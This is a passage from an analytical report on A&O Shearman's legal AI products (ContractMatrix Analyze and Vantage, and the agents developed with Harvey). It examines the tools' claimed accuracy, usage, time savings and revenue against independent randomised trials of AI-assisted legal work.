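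The firm still credited Microsoft and Harvey when it launched a new module in July 2025, and Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026) named ContractMatrix and Harvey as the firm's legal workflow platforms. These announcements don't specify which models the products use. The models have probably changed, since GPT-4 is long out of date and a supplier can switch to a newer model without renaming the product.

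If the firm changed suppliers, it could keep its benches and playbooks, because they are documents and written rules. But it would have to rewrite some prompts and repeat much of the testing, since a different model can respond differently to the same instructions.

### Analyze: checking a contract against a playbook

In July 2025 A&O Shearman added Analyze, a module that reviews a whole contract against a client's playbook. A playbook is a set of written rules about which terms a company prefers, will accept or will refuse.

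Analyze produces a list of issues marked red, amber or green, with suggested changes that would bring the contract within the rules. If a company wants its suppliers to accept liability of at least a year's fees, for example, its playbook might mark a limit of a year's fees or more green, six months to a year amber, and anything lower red. It could also mark a contract with no clause on the subject red, so Analyze can catch some omissions that a lawyer working clause by clause would miss.

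A&O Shearman announced in *Analyze Is The New ContractMatrix Module* (2025) that early users had reported accuracy above 95% with playbooks developed by experts. The announcement does not define accuracy or give the number of contracts the users checked. If accuracy means the share of playbook rules that Analyze judged correctly, a contract checked against 40 rules would have two errors on average at 95%. If the errors were independent, about one contract in eight would have none.

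The type of error also matters, and an overall accuracy figure does not separate false reds from false greens. A lawyer can dismiss a false red in a minute or two. A false green is worse, because a lawyer short of time will look at the reds and ambers first and may never reopen the clause.

The 95% figure also applies only to expert-built playbooks, so an expert has to write the rules carefully before the software can save any work. Many companies' rules are partly unwritten and known only to their senior lawyers. An experienced colleague can apply a rule such as "limit liability to a reasonable amount", but for software, the playbook has to define what counts as reasonable for each kind of contract.

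Esi Armah-Tetteh, a senior associate, said Analyze gave her the confidence to find and change key provisions much faster. She expected clients to use it in-house too. That would be convenient for them, but could also remove some of the review work they had been paying the firm to do.

### Vantage: reviewing thousands of documents

ContractMatrix Vantage, which the firm also launched in 2025, applies legal analysis to large collections of documents. While Analyze helps a lawyer negotiate one contract, Vantage suits a client that has already signed thousands and needs to know what they contain, perhaps because the law has changed.

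MarginMatrix and IBORMatrix did the same kind of job. But with a language model, a lawyer can write much of the test in ordinary language, and the model can apply it to clauses that express the same idea in different words.

A&O Shearman's *Joshua Mercer* describes Vantage projects in cyber security law, derivatives, restructuring and leveraged finance (lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt). Mercer also helps develop digital playbooks that imitate context-dependent decisions. A simple search can find every contract with a termination clause, but lawyers more often ask whether a particular client could end a particular contract under the new rules, given the type of customer and the country whose law applies. The answer may depend on four or five clauses read together.

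The firm has used Vantage for a large US bank, to compare contracts with playbooks based on the bank's regulatory requirements. The firm has not named the bank or published the results. Vantage won a *Financial Times* award in 2025 for turning legal services into products, which suggests how the industry saw it but doesn't measure its accuracy.

The firm's main safeguard, checking by lawyers, is harder to apply to large reviews. An associate can read every tracked change in one loan agreement, but if lawyers had to reread 10,000 contracts in full to check the software, the client would gain little from using it. They could check a random sample and every result that the software marks as uncertain, but the firm does not appear to have said how much of Vantage's output its lawyers review.

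A faulty rule in a playbook also affects every contract it covers. A team of human reviewers would make more varied mistakes, some of which would cancel out or be noticed by a colleague. But once a lawyer finds the faulty rule, the firm can correct it and review the whole collection again, which would be very expensive with people.

### The loan transfer module

The clearest example of the firm's lawyers building a tool for their own field is a Vantage module for loan transfers, which deals with a consequence of the EU's sixth Capital Requirements Directive (CRD VI).

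Some EU countries, including France and Italy, already prohibit non-EU banks from lending directly to borrowers there. From 11 January 2027, CRD VI will also restrict direct lending in the countries that have allowed it, by requiring non-EU banks to have a licensed branch, according to *Third-country bank and non-bank lending into the EU post-CRD VI* (2026).

Trade Finance Global discusses exceptions for lending between banks, lending within a corporate group, and reverse solicitation, in which the customer approaches the bank without any prompting. Reverse solicitation might cover a bank that joins a syndicate (a group of banks that share one large loan) if it played no part in winning the business. The bank would still need controls on its marketing to EU borrowers, and it was uncertain how regulators would react.

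Banks often sell their shares of syndicated loans or move them between companies in the same group. Each loan agreement has its own conditions for this. Suppose a New York bank holds shares in 2,000 loans to EU companies and wants to move them to its licensed subsidiary in Frankfurt. For each loan, someone has to check whether the borrower must consent, whether transfers within the group are exempt, and whether silence counts as consent after a certain number of days. The answer may change if the borrower has missed a payment.

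A&O Shearman's *AI leadership*, published around the end of 2025, describes the firm's Regulatory, Finance and MIG teams building the module together. It does not list each team's tasks, but they are fairly easy to infer. Regulatory lawyers would know which loans the directive affects. Finance lawyers would know how transfer clauses work and where borrowers hide restrictions, such as in a definition near the front of the agreement. MIG could turn that knowledge into a playbook and try it on real documents.

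Francesca Bennetts, the MIG partner, said the firm was "distilling 20–30 years' worth" of its lawyers' knowledge into such tools. In the transfer module, that knowledge would include the questions to ask as well as sample wording. This goes further than the version of ContractMatrix that clients licensed in 2023, which they filled with their own precedents.

Some questions that CRD VI raises can't be answered from the loan agreement, such as whether the borrower approached the bank unprompted. The evidence for that is in emails, marketing records and what was said in meetings. The New York bank could use the module to find which loans it is free to transfer, but its lawyers would still have to investigate which ones it needs to transfer.

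The firm began the prototype before the rules applied because, Bennetts said, it knew how difficult clients find regulatory projects. A legal deadline is commercially attractive because many banks face the same problem at once and the firm can reuse most of the work. But the rules can change, as they did with Margin Xchange. A module on an existing product is probably cheaper to abandon than a separate platform, although the firm would still lose the hours its lawyers spent on it.

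## What are the AI agents that the firm announced with Harvey in 2025?

In April 2025, A&O Shearman and Harvey announced four AI agents for specialist legal work: antitrust filing analysis, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. The firm planned to use the agents itself and sell them to clients and other law firms. *A&O Shearman Receives AI Revenue Share from Harvey* (Obiajulu, 2025) dates the announcement to 6 April.

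### The four agents

According to A&O Shearman (2025), the agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks using the documents for a particular matter and "curated data", which probably means reference material that the firm's lawyers have selected and checked.

The firm explained some of the agents better than others. The antitrust agent helps companies planning to merge, which often need approval from competition authorities in several countries. According to Bowie's *A&O Shearman's Advanced Legal AI Is Revolutionizing Partner-Level Work*, it uses the companies' financial figures to work out which of more than 130 jurisdictions they must file in.

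Filippo Crosara, a leveraged finance partner, said the loan agent could review loan agreements, extract data and compare terms across a portfolio. A fund that has lent to 80 companies might use it to find which borrowers can take on more debt without the fund's permission.

The firm named the other two fields but did not describe the agents' tasks in them. Fund formation means setting up an investment fund, including its agreement with investors and the special terms that some of them negotiate. In cybersecurity, a suitable task might be working out which regulators a company must notify after a data breach, because that also means applying many countries' rules to one set of facts.

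David Wakeling, head of MIG, said the agents "do in minutes what previously took several hours". The firm gave no timings for individual agents and did not say whether the minutes include the time a lawyer spends checking the result.

Filing analysis is a sensible place to save time. It takes senior lawyers hours, but Bowie noted that firms face pressure to price it competitively. If the price is already low and roughly fixed, the firm keeps most of the savings.

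### How an agent could work through merger filings

According to its public description, the antitrust agent works out filing requirements from financial figures, identifies missing information and drafts requests asking each party for it. The firm does not appear to have published a sample of the output, so the example below is invented, apart from the UK rule.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a software company. Many countries' filing rules depend on the companies' local turnover, and some also depend on assets or market share. The agent needs each company's turnover in each country. It also needs information on who controls each company, because the rules often count sales across a corporate group. Some facts will usually be missing, since published accounts may give one figure for "Asia-Pacific" and none for the countries within it.

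| Country | Rule | What the documents show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each company has local turnover above €50m | Buyer €300m, target €60m | File |
| B | Combined local turnover is above €200m, and each company's is above €20m | Buyer €190m, target unknown | Depends on the target |
| C | Each company has local turnover above €50m | Buyer €5m, target unknown | No filing |
| UK (one of its tests) | One company meets thresholds for turnover and share of supply, and the other has a link to the UK | Buyer has enough turnover but its share of supply is unknown; target has UK customers | Depends on the buyer |

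A&O Shearman's *Stormy skies for tech deals as antitrust scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the UK test as new. Share of supply means a company's share of a particular kind of goods or services sold in the UK.

The target's turnover is missing for both B and C, but it matters only in B. In C the buyer is too small for the rule to apply, whatever the target's turnover. In B the companies must file if the target's turnover is above €20m, since the combined total would then be at least €210m. A well-designed agent would draft a question for the target about B but not C. Across 130 jurisdictions, that could save the companies dozens of unnecessary questions.

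The lawyer might then receive a table of countries, with the rule and calculation behind each result, and a short list of questions for each company. Once the answers arrived, the agent could update the affected rows.

The most serious error would be a result of "no filing" for a deal that requires one. Authorities can fine companies that complete a deal without a required filing, and the mistake could be one row among a hundred correct ones. For example, if the agent's data lacked the new UK test, it would miss every deal that only that test covers. Leaving out a parent company's sales could make the results wrong for many countries.

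Once the figures are ready, ordinary software can compare them with the thresholds, much as MarginMatrix applied rules that people had coded. A language model is more useful for finding the figures in company documents, matching them to each country's definitions and drafting the questions. The firm has not said whether the model also does the arithmetic or passes it to ordinary software, which would be easier to check.

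### How senior lawyers shaped the agents

Senior lawyers developed the agents with Harvey and Wakeling's 30-person team, which spans MIG and the firm's AI advisory practice, according to Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*. The lawyers showed how they approached problems and then evaluated the AI's attempts to do the same, according to Bowie's account of a *Financial Times* report. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, described the training as teaching the model "how to think and how to reason like a partner". The agents used OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

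As with the tuning the firm promised ContractMatrix clients, this training could have changed the model itself or only its instructions, and neither company has said which. In the merger example, a partner's method might be to settle who controls each company, rule out countries where the deal is plainly too small, and only then ask for more figures. A lawyer could write those steps as instructions without anyone retraining a model. The firm could also take written instructions to another supplier more easily than a model Harvey had trained.

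They also have not said how many lawyers judged the results, how many tasks they tried or how often they rejected an answer. Merger filings would allow a much stronger test than asking a partner whether an answer looks right. The firm knows where its clients filed in past deals, so it could run the agent on 100 of those deals and count the countries the agent missed. Lawyers who had not helped to build the agent should mark the results, because those who did may overlook the same countries. The firm does not appear to have published such a test.

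### The revenue-sharing agreement

A&O Shearman and Harvey offered the agents to large companies, financial institutions and law firms, either by subscription or for a fee based on use. A subscription would suit a bank that reviews loans every day, while a company that makes an acquisition every few years would probably prefer to pay by use.

The firm said it would "share in the software revenue" but did not say what percentage it would receive, who would set the prices, or whether Harvey could build similar products with other law firms. Legal Tech Monitor's *Inside the Agentic AI Tools A&O Shearman Built With Harvey* (2025) described the arrangement as allowing the firm to license the tools to others, so the firm may do some of the selling itself.

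The agreement gives the firm a different role from the one it has as Harvey's customer, or as the owner of ContractMatrix.

| Product | What the firm contributes | How the money flows |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's assistant | Users and feedback | The firm pays Harvey |
| ContractMatrix | The application and the lawyers' knowledge | Clients pay the firm, which rents technology from Harvey and Microsoft |
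| The 2025 agents | Senior lawyers' methods and evaluation | Customers pay for the agents, and the firm and Harvey share the revenue |

An ordinary customer wants low prices from Harvey and can switch to a competitor. A&O Shearman also shares the revenue from the agents, so it gains when other law firms buy them and could lose that income if it fell out with Harvey.

In return, the firm gets engineers and a sales channel that it would struggle to build alone. Wakeling told Legal IT Insider that the firm's priority was not to copy a Silicon Valley start-up by hiring many engineers and data scientists. Harvey worked with about 250 law firms when the agreement was announced. By September 2026 it had more than 3,000 customers of all kinds and over $400m in annual recurring revenue, according to a post by Weinberg cited in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026).

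Even so, the agents are unlikely to change the firm's finances directly. If they brought in a tenth of Harvey's $400m and A&O Shearman took a quarter of that, the firm would receive $10m a year, less than 0.3% of its $3.7bn revenue. It could gain more by doing its own work more cheaply or by attracting clients who want a technically capable firm. Artificial Lawyer's *A&O Shearman To Profit Share With Harvey on Agentic Tools* (2025) describes "a strong marketing element" in the announcement.

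### Should a law firm sell its expertise to rivals?

Artificial Lawyer doubted that the agents would threaten any work the firm's partners wanted to keep. It thought the firm was more likely to be getting to market early by selling help with tasks that would become cheap and standardised anyway. This argument is persuasive for merger filings. A rival that buys the agent gets help with the list of countries, but the companies still need lawyers to persuade the authorities to approve the deal.

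Keeping the agents private would also protect the firm only if rivals could not get similar tools elsewhere. Artificial Lawyer noted that Macfarlanes, another London firm, had recently agreed to build products for clients with Harvey. In the US, Debevoise & Plimpton sells a subscription platform that helps clients to deploy AI, and Cooley arranged to give a group of start-ups free use of a workspace it had developed, according to ABA Journal's *Should law firms share AI tools with their clients and peers?*

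But Helen Fan, chief AI officer of MagStone Law, said most firms were afraid of "licensing their own secret sauce to their peers". She also asked why clients would pay a law firm for something they could do themselves. A company that can produce its own list of filings might still bring the difficult ones to A&O Shearman, or it might take the list to a cheaper firm.

Rivals have reasons to hesitate too. An antitrust analysis can reveal an unannounced merger, so a rival would need to be sure that nobody at A&O Shearman could see what it entered. It would also be relying on a competitor's reading of the law, so it would want to know who would be liable for a missed filing. The public descriptions of the agents do not make either point clear. According to Artificial Lawyer, law firms had offered products to each other before, with little effect on the market.

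The risk of selling the agents to rivals depends on how much expertise they contain. Wakeling said the firm had put the "brains" of some of the world's best lawyers into its technology. If that includes the judgement for which clients pay the highest fees, the firm could lose far more from the sale than it would earn from a share of software revenue. The sale is fairly safe if the agents mainly handle laborious work with clear rules, but then comparing them to partners would overstate their ability.

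The antitrust agent seems relatively safe because it mostly applies published rules. Loan review is riskier because borrowers pay specialists in large part for knowing which terms are unusual and which ones a lender will give up.

### What happened after the announcement

Bowie reported that the firms expected to start selling the technology later in 2025. In July of that year, Legal Tech Monitor described the tools as already developed by A&O Shearman and Harvey. But around the end of 2025, A&O Shearman's *AI leadership* highlighted Analyze and ContractMatrix Vantage as the firm's new products.

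In mid-November 2026 A&O Shearman's web page on AI still described the agents' release in the future tense and invited readers to get in touch. The firm may not have updated the page. However, it has named ContractMatrix customers before, so it would have had good reason to publicise a sale of the agents.

Neither A&O Shearman nor Harvey appears to have published a release date, a customer's name or a measured result for any of the four agents by late 2026. It is therefore unclear whether any rival law firm has bought one.

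Harvey claims that A&O Shearman saved "thousands of hours" by automating work in mergers, antitrust and fund formation with jointly developed tools. This is the closest thing to a reported result, and it suggests that the firm's own lawyers have used at least some of the agents. But Harvey's example of such a tool is ContractMatrix, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from the agents. The total is also modest for a firm of this size. Saving 7,000 hours, for example, would be two hours for each of the 3,500 lawyers Harvey mentions, and Harvey does not say over what period the hours were saved.

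Chronicle.lu's account of the firm's November 2026 announcement gives a combined count of activity in ContractMatrix and Harvey, with no separate figure for the agents. If lawyers use the agents inside Harvey, the count may include them.

Harvey has started building a fund formation product with Latham & Watkins, a competitor of A&O Shearman. Latham announced the project on 27 October (Latham & Watkins, 2026). According to *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026), the firm's chief information officer, Rene Mendoza, described a separate product within Harvey that would combine agents with document analysis, project management and process automation. Harvey could later offer it to other law firms.

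The Latham project suggests that the 2025 agreement gave A&O Shearman no lasting exclusivity in fund formation. It does not show that A&O Shearman's fund formation agent failed, because the new product seems broader. If both products reach the market, the two firms will compete for Harvey's customers.

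## How much were the tools used, and what did they save and earn?

By September 2026 nearly every lawyer at A&O Shearman was using its AI tools at least occasionally. The evidence that the tools saved time is weaker, because the firm and its suppliers have published estimates without explaining their methods. Income from selling the tools has grown but is still a small part of the firm's revenue.

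### How many lawyers used them

After the 2022–23 trial of Harvey, most of the published figures were about ContractMatrix.

| Date | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Over 1,000 of the firm's lawyers use ContractMatrix | A&O Shearman |
| August 2024 | More than 1,000 lawyers use ContractMatrix | Microsoft, sponsored article |
| Undated, after the May 2024 merger | 1,900 lawyers use ContractMatrix | Microsoft, company feature |
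| Undated, 2024 or later | Around 2,000 lawyers use ContractMatrix daily, and Harvey helps 4,000 staff | Harvey, customer study |
| September 2026 | 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers use the firm's AI tools, with more than 558,000 activities in the month | Chronicle.lu |

ContractMatrix probably gained users after the launch, but it is hard to tell how fast. The August 2024 figure matches the one from December 2023, so Microsoft may have reused the earlier figure. The merger brought in Shearman & Sterling's lawyers, which could explain part of the rise to 1,900.

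Harvey's figure of 2,000 daily users is hard to reconcile with the others. If 1,900 lawyers used ContractMatrix at all, nearly all of them would have had to start opening it every working day. Many of the firm's nearly 4,000 lawyers also work in fields such as litigation, where they rarely draft contracts. More likely, about 2,000 lawyers used the tool occasionally and Harvey meant "daily" loosely.

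A profile of the firm on the website of LegalTechTalk, a conference it sponsored in June 2026, put the number of lawyers using ContractMatrix only in the "hundreds". That could be old marketing text or another loose description. By about the end of 2025, A&O Shearman said all its lawyers had access to ContractMatrix, but that doesn't show how many used it.

The percentages for September 2026 are better evidence because they cover a stated month and group of people. The figure for partners is more surprising, since partners do less drafting and document review than associates. But a lawyer who asked Harvey one question that month probably counts the same as one who used it all day.

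The closest earlier figure is Harvey's statement in early 2023 that about 80% of the firm used its product each month. On that comparison, AI use spread from most of the firm to nearly all its lawyers in three and a half years. About a quarter of the firm used Harvey daily in 2023. A newer daily figure would better show whether AI had become part of ordinary work, but the firm does not appear to have published one.

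### Why the counts can't be compared

Chronicle.lu's account of the firm's announcement does not define an "activity". The term could cover almost anything the software records, whereas a user is a person and a query is one request.

If an associate searches a bench for a clause, asks for a redraft and accepts the tracked changes, that is one user and two queries, but it could be three activities. If the associate then checks the whole contract against a playbook of 40 rules, the software might record one more activity or 40 more. An agent could raise the count in the same way, without the lawyer doing anything extra.

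The 558,000 activities of September 2026 therefore do not mean that use had risen 14-fold from the trial's 40,000 queries. The trial also lasted for months, and the firm was smaller then.

The total still suggests that many lawyers used the tools often. Divided among 93% of nearly 4,000 lawyers, it comes to about 150 activities each, or seven every working day. The average would be lower if the total includes use by other staff, and a small group of heavy users could account for much of the activity.

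### Two to three hours a week

Harvey claims in its customer study that A&O Shearman's staff save an average of two to three hours a week on routine tasks such as summarising, analysing and translating. For 4,000 people, that would be 8,000 to 12,000 hours a week. Over a year of 46 working weeks, the midpoint would be 460,000 hours, equal to the work of 250 people at 40 hours a week.

Lawyers who bill by the hour log their time, so a saving that large should appear in the firm's records. The firm could compare the hours recorded on similar jobs before and after its lawyers had Harvey's software, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. Harvey does not explain where its figure comes from.

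The figure is also very close to the "couple hours a week-plus" that Wakeling estimated in early 2023. Lawyers have since used the tools much more, and the models have improved greatly. A new measurement would probably have given a different number, so Harvey may be repeating that early guess.

### Seven hours a contract

The best-known claim about ContractMatrix is that it saves seven hours on a contract negotiation. When A&O Shearman launched the tool in December 2023, it said the saving was around seven hours "in some cases". The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Allen & Overy Develops AI Contract Tool for Clients, Market* (2023) reported this as "up to seven hours".

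By August 2024 the claimed saving had grown. In Microsoft's sponsored article, Wakeling estimated that the tool saved an average of seven hours per contract review, a productivity gain of about 30%. Microsoft's own feature left out the word "estimates" and presented the average as a saving the firm was already making.

Over eight months, the reported saving of seven hours changed from a best case for negotiating a contract to an average for reviewing one. ContractMatrix may have improved enough to raise the average to the earlier best case. If so, the best case should have improved too, but the firm never announced a higher figure for it. Harvey claims a saving of "up to an estimated 7 hours on average", which could mean either a maximum or an average.

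The difference is large. If the tool saved seven hours on one contract in four and one hour on each of the others, it would save seven hours in some cases but an average of two and a half hours per contract.

Some later accounts stretched the claim further. Hickman reported in *A&O Shearman improves efficiency using new AI tool built on Microsoft Azure* that the whole firm had improved its efficiency by 30%, although the original figure covered only contract reviews. The article appeared in a magazine published with Microsoft's support. London Futurists titled its podcast with Wakeling "Gen AI cuts costs by 30%", but a firm still pays an associate's full salary when it saves some of the associate's time.

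If the seven hours saved are 30% of the time a review took without the tool, the tool cut the average review from about 23 hours to about 16. Harvey's study supports this reading, because it describes a 30% cut in review time. But Microsoft's "productivity gain" could mean that lawyers do 30% more work per hour, in which case the average review would have fallen from about 30 hours to 23.

Either starting point is plausible for a long loan agreement that goes through several rounds of negotiation, but both are far too high for a simple confidentiality agreement, which might take two hours in total. The average therefore depends heavily on which contracts it includes. The firm, Microsoft and Harvey don't give the number or type of contracts, or say whether the saving allows for the time lawyers spend checking the tool's suggestions.

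The only named source for the average is Wakeling, who led the team that built ContractMatrix and was selling it to clients. The estimate appeared in a paid article, which a note at the end describes as "non-independent content" from a commercial deal with Guardian Labs, the *Guardian* newspaper's branded-content studio. Microsoft and Harvey, as suppliers, also benefit from an impressive figure.

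Wakeling was well placed to hear from lawyers how much time they saved, and the estimate may be roughly right for large contracts. But the later articles appear to repeat it without adding new measurements.

### What independent trials found about speed

Researchers have tested AI on legal work in randomised trials, assigning people by chance to work with or without it. The trials below studied law students rather than experienced lawyers and did not test Harvey or ContractMatrix, but they still help in judging whether a saving of around 30% is realistic.

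*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these trials, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 59 students. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer products in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: Vincent AI, a legal assistant that bases its answers on legal sources, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The study involved 127 students (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency*, 2025). Each did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

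AI raised the students' productivity on five of the six tasks, by between 50% and 130%. At the same quality, a 50% rise would cut the time for a job by a third, and a 130% rise by more than half. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave ranges of about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. A 30% saving on contract reviews is therefore quite believable, even with models from 2024.

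AI improved the quality of the students' work on four of the six tasks, but not on contract drafting. The tools did especially well on persuasive letters and on analysing complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the research. The companies behind the tools provided free access for the students but no money.

A more recent trial tested a task closer to checking a contract against a playbook. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for courts that handle debt collection cases in which the debtor never responds. A court should approve such a claim only if the files meet certain requirements, such as showing when the debtor last paid. The tool checks each requirement, recommends an answer and shows the passages that support it.

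The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with files averaging about 55 pages per case. Students with the tool took 26% less time on the average requirement, and their accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, so they made about half as many errors.

The tool saved the most time, 34%, when students had to search through pages of evidence for the date of the last payment. It saved only 18% when they had to trace who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and a saving that small could have been due to chance. If the same pattern holds for contracts, ContractMatrix would save more time finding terms in long documents than deciding whether they suit the deal.

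The time saved also depends on the kind of help AI gives. Worledge and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. When it gave them a summary instead, neither their speed nor the quality of their work improved, perhaps because they still had to read the original. Summarising is one of the routine tasks on which Harvey says A&O Shearman's staff save time.

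### Accuracy and the cost of checking

Critics of Allen & Overy's launch of Harvey argued that people are bad at checking text that looks right. The debt collection trial partly supports them. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Overall, the tool still prevented more errors than it caused. Students using it were also slightly more accurate than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

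These students saw the exact passage each recommendation was based on, which made checking quick. Lawyers using ContractMatrix have a similar advantage only when a suggestion comes from a bench.

LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported on another study, which compared 13 AI tools with a group of in-house commercial lawyers on 30 contract drafting tasks. The lawyers' first drafts were reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate, 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best AI tool 73.3%.

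The best tool produced 22 reliable drafts in 30 tasks, one more than the best lawyer. Its lead of five over the average lawyer is more meaningful. But a lawyer would still have had to check all 30 drafts to find the eight unreliable ones. The test also compared AI with lawyers working without it, so it doesn't measure how well or how quickly a lawyer works with AI.

Checking AI's work can use up all the time it saves. In Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a senior associate described asking a junior colleague to double-check analysis from Microsoft Copilot because it was vital to a case. The check took more time than Copilot had saved. This is one anecdote, but it is relevant to A&O Shearman because the firm's clients can lose millions from a badly drafted contract.

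In a survey by the team that ran the drafting test, 35% of respondents chose easier checking as the most important factor in getting people to use AI more, while 21% chose better accuracy. ContractMatrix's tracked changes make checking easier.

AI can also make good work worse, but it helped law students in a trial that Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* described in spring 2026. About 100 students worked through a series of tasks on one client problem. Those who used AI to draw together the legal sources did 50% to 70% better than the others and finished sooner. They kept an advantage in the next task, which everyone did without AI.

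At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI, and newer models may be better editors. A&O Shearman's lawyers often start from a strong precedent, so they have more to lose from a poor revision than someone starting with a weak draft.

### Whether lawyers feel confident

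Lawyers can use AI every month without feeling confident about it. The research company Chambers and Partners surveyed 4,853 associates at 64 leading US law firms and published the results in April 2026. Evans, Mohan and Williams-Range (2026) reported in *Law Firm AI Rollouts Depend On Buy-In, Not Bigger Budgets* that many associates did not yet feel confident with the new tools. Evans works for Chambers, and the other two work for the law firm Gibson Dunn.

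Associates' confidence was highest at firms that trained people well and whose senior lawyers embraced the technology, and was not strongly linked to how much their firms spent on AI. If the same is true at A&O Shearman, the fact that 96% of partners used its AI tools in September 2026 is a good sign for its associates.

A third of the associates named Harvey as the most valuable AI tool in their daily work, ahead of Microsoft Copilot at 13% and ChatGPT at 11%. But opinions of Harvey varied widely between firms, and some of the firms with the best results did not use it. Associates at firms that do a lot of technology work for clients were more likely to report low confidence, so A&O Shearman can't assume that advising clients on AI makes its own lawyers comfortable with it.

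In the debt collection trial, students who had the tool made far fewer errors but rated their confidence only 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. A&O Shearman does not appear to have published a survey of its lawyers' confidence.

### What ContractMatrix earned

Bowie said ContractMatrix grew from five clients at its launch to more than 40 large organisations by 2025, including the investment group Prosus, the Japanese energy group Jera and the Dutch wind turbine company Sif. "We can actually create revenues from being part of that change," Wakeling said of AI's effect on the firm.

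The number of clients is only a rough guide to income. A company that buys access for ten lawyers counts the same as a bank that buys it for 500, and the firm has not published its prices.

Press reports put ContractMatrix's revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20m to $99m in one year, it would account for between 0.5% and 2.7% of the firm's total revenue.

Even the low end would be a good result by the standards of the firm's earlier products. Aosphere, its online subscription business, took about 15 years to pass £10m in annual revenue. But not all of the new product's revenue would be profit, because the firm has to pay Harvey and Microsoft and gives up fees when lawyers work on the product instead of for clients.

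Reports of the firm's November 2026 announcement differ on whether revenue or demand had risen ninefold. According to Chronicle.lu, whose report closely follows the announcement, demand for ContractMatrix AI services rose ninefold over the previous twelve months.

Demand is a much looser term than revenue. It could mean client enquiries, new contracts or the number of documents the software processed. A single bank sending in 10,000 documents for review could multiply that number without raising revenue nearly as much. If revenue had risen ninefold to, say, $45m, it would have been only $5m a year earlier, when ContractMatrix already had more than 40 clients. That is possible, but until the firm publishes revenue for both years, it is safer to read the ninefold rise as one in demand.

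"AI services" also seems to cover more than software licences. The firm announced at the same time that it had won contracts to provide AI-powered legal services in several countries. A bank that hires the firm to review thousands of contracts with ContractMatrix Vantage is buying lawyers' work as well as software, so it is hard to say how much of the fee is for the AI.

### What happened to fixed fees

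The firm's income from fixed fees rose 15% in two years, partly because of AI, according to LawFuel. Most of its fees were still hourly.

A rise in fixed-fee income is weak evidence that AI saves time, because faster work on a fixed-fee job raises the firm's profit but not its income. For AI to raise that income, the firm has to win more fixed-fee work, charge more for it or move clients over from hourly billing.

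AI could help with all of these. A firm that can predict how long a tool will take to review 2,000 contracts can offer a fixed price with less risk of losing money. But clients had been asking for fixed fees long before generative AI, and ordinary price rises would also increase the total. LawFuel does not say how much of the growth came from AI.

The rise is also modest, at about 7% a year. The firm's total revenue in the year to April 2026 was about 6% higher than the roughly $3.5bn given in the merger announcement of May 2024. If the two periods roughly match, fixed fees have become only a slightly larger share of revenue. For example, if they were 20% of revenue at the merger, they would be about 22% now.

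Profit would be a better place to look for an effect. Profit before tax rose 14% in the year to April 2026, while revenue stayed level. Savings from AI could have caused the rise, but so could cutting duplicate costs after the firm's recent merger. To separate the two, the firm would have to compare its profit on fixed-fee jobs that used AI with profit on similar jobs that didn't, and it does not appear to have published those figures.

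LawFuel expects clients to tolerate higher margins on fixed fees only until they discover how little time the work took. Wakeling said the firm wanted "more upfront client conversations" about how AI could change the work and its economics (Harris-Davison, 2026, *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools*).

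## What did the firm commit to in November 2026?

On 5 November 2026, A&O Shearman announced a five-year expansion of its AI strategy, which it valued at $1.1bn (£816m). Each practice, a group of lawyers who work in one field such as antitrust or tax, is to spend at least 3% of its time building AI tools for that field.

### The terms

Most of the $1.1bn is the value of the lawyers' time, according to *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years* (Peacock, 2026).

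Accounts of the 3% differ slightly. Chronicle.lu describes it as a share of each practice's time, and Harris-Davison as a share of its billable hours. A practice that gives up 3% of its billable hours loses income. If the target is 3% of all its time, which includes unbilled work such as training, administration and pitching to new clients, the practice could meet part of it by cutting unbilled meetings.

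Practice heads can reportedly choose which lawyers do the work, and the firm will track the hours. Bloomberg Law's *A&O Shearman Targets 2,000-Hour Mark for Associate Bonuses* (2024) reported that associates in the US needed at least 2,000 hours a year to qualify for a bonus. Three per cent of that is 60 hours, so a practice of 100 such lawyers would have to contribute roughly 6,000 hours a year. Its head could ask everyone for 60 hours or take three lawyers off client work altogether.

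The choice affects what the practice can build. Sixty hours a year is little more than an hour a week, which is enough to test a playbook or correct a model's answers, but probably not to design a product. David Wakeling, now the firm's global head of AI, had to step away from client work to build the prototype of MarginMatrix. But lawyers who leave client work for a year stop seeing what the other side asks for in current deals, so a practice may need a few full-time builders and many part-time testers.

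The firm has nearly 4,000 lawyers, so 3% of their time is equivalent to about 120 people working full time. Wakeling's team had 30 people when the firm announced its agents in 2025.

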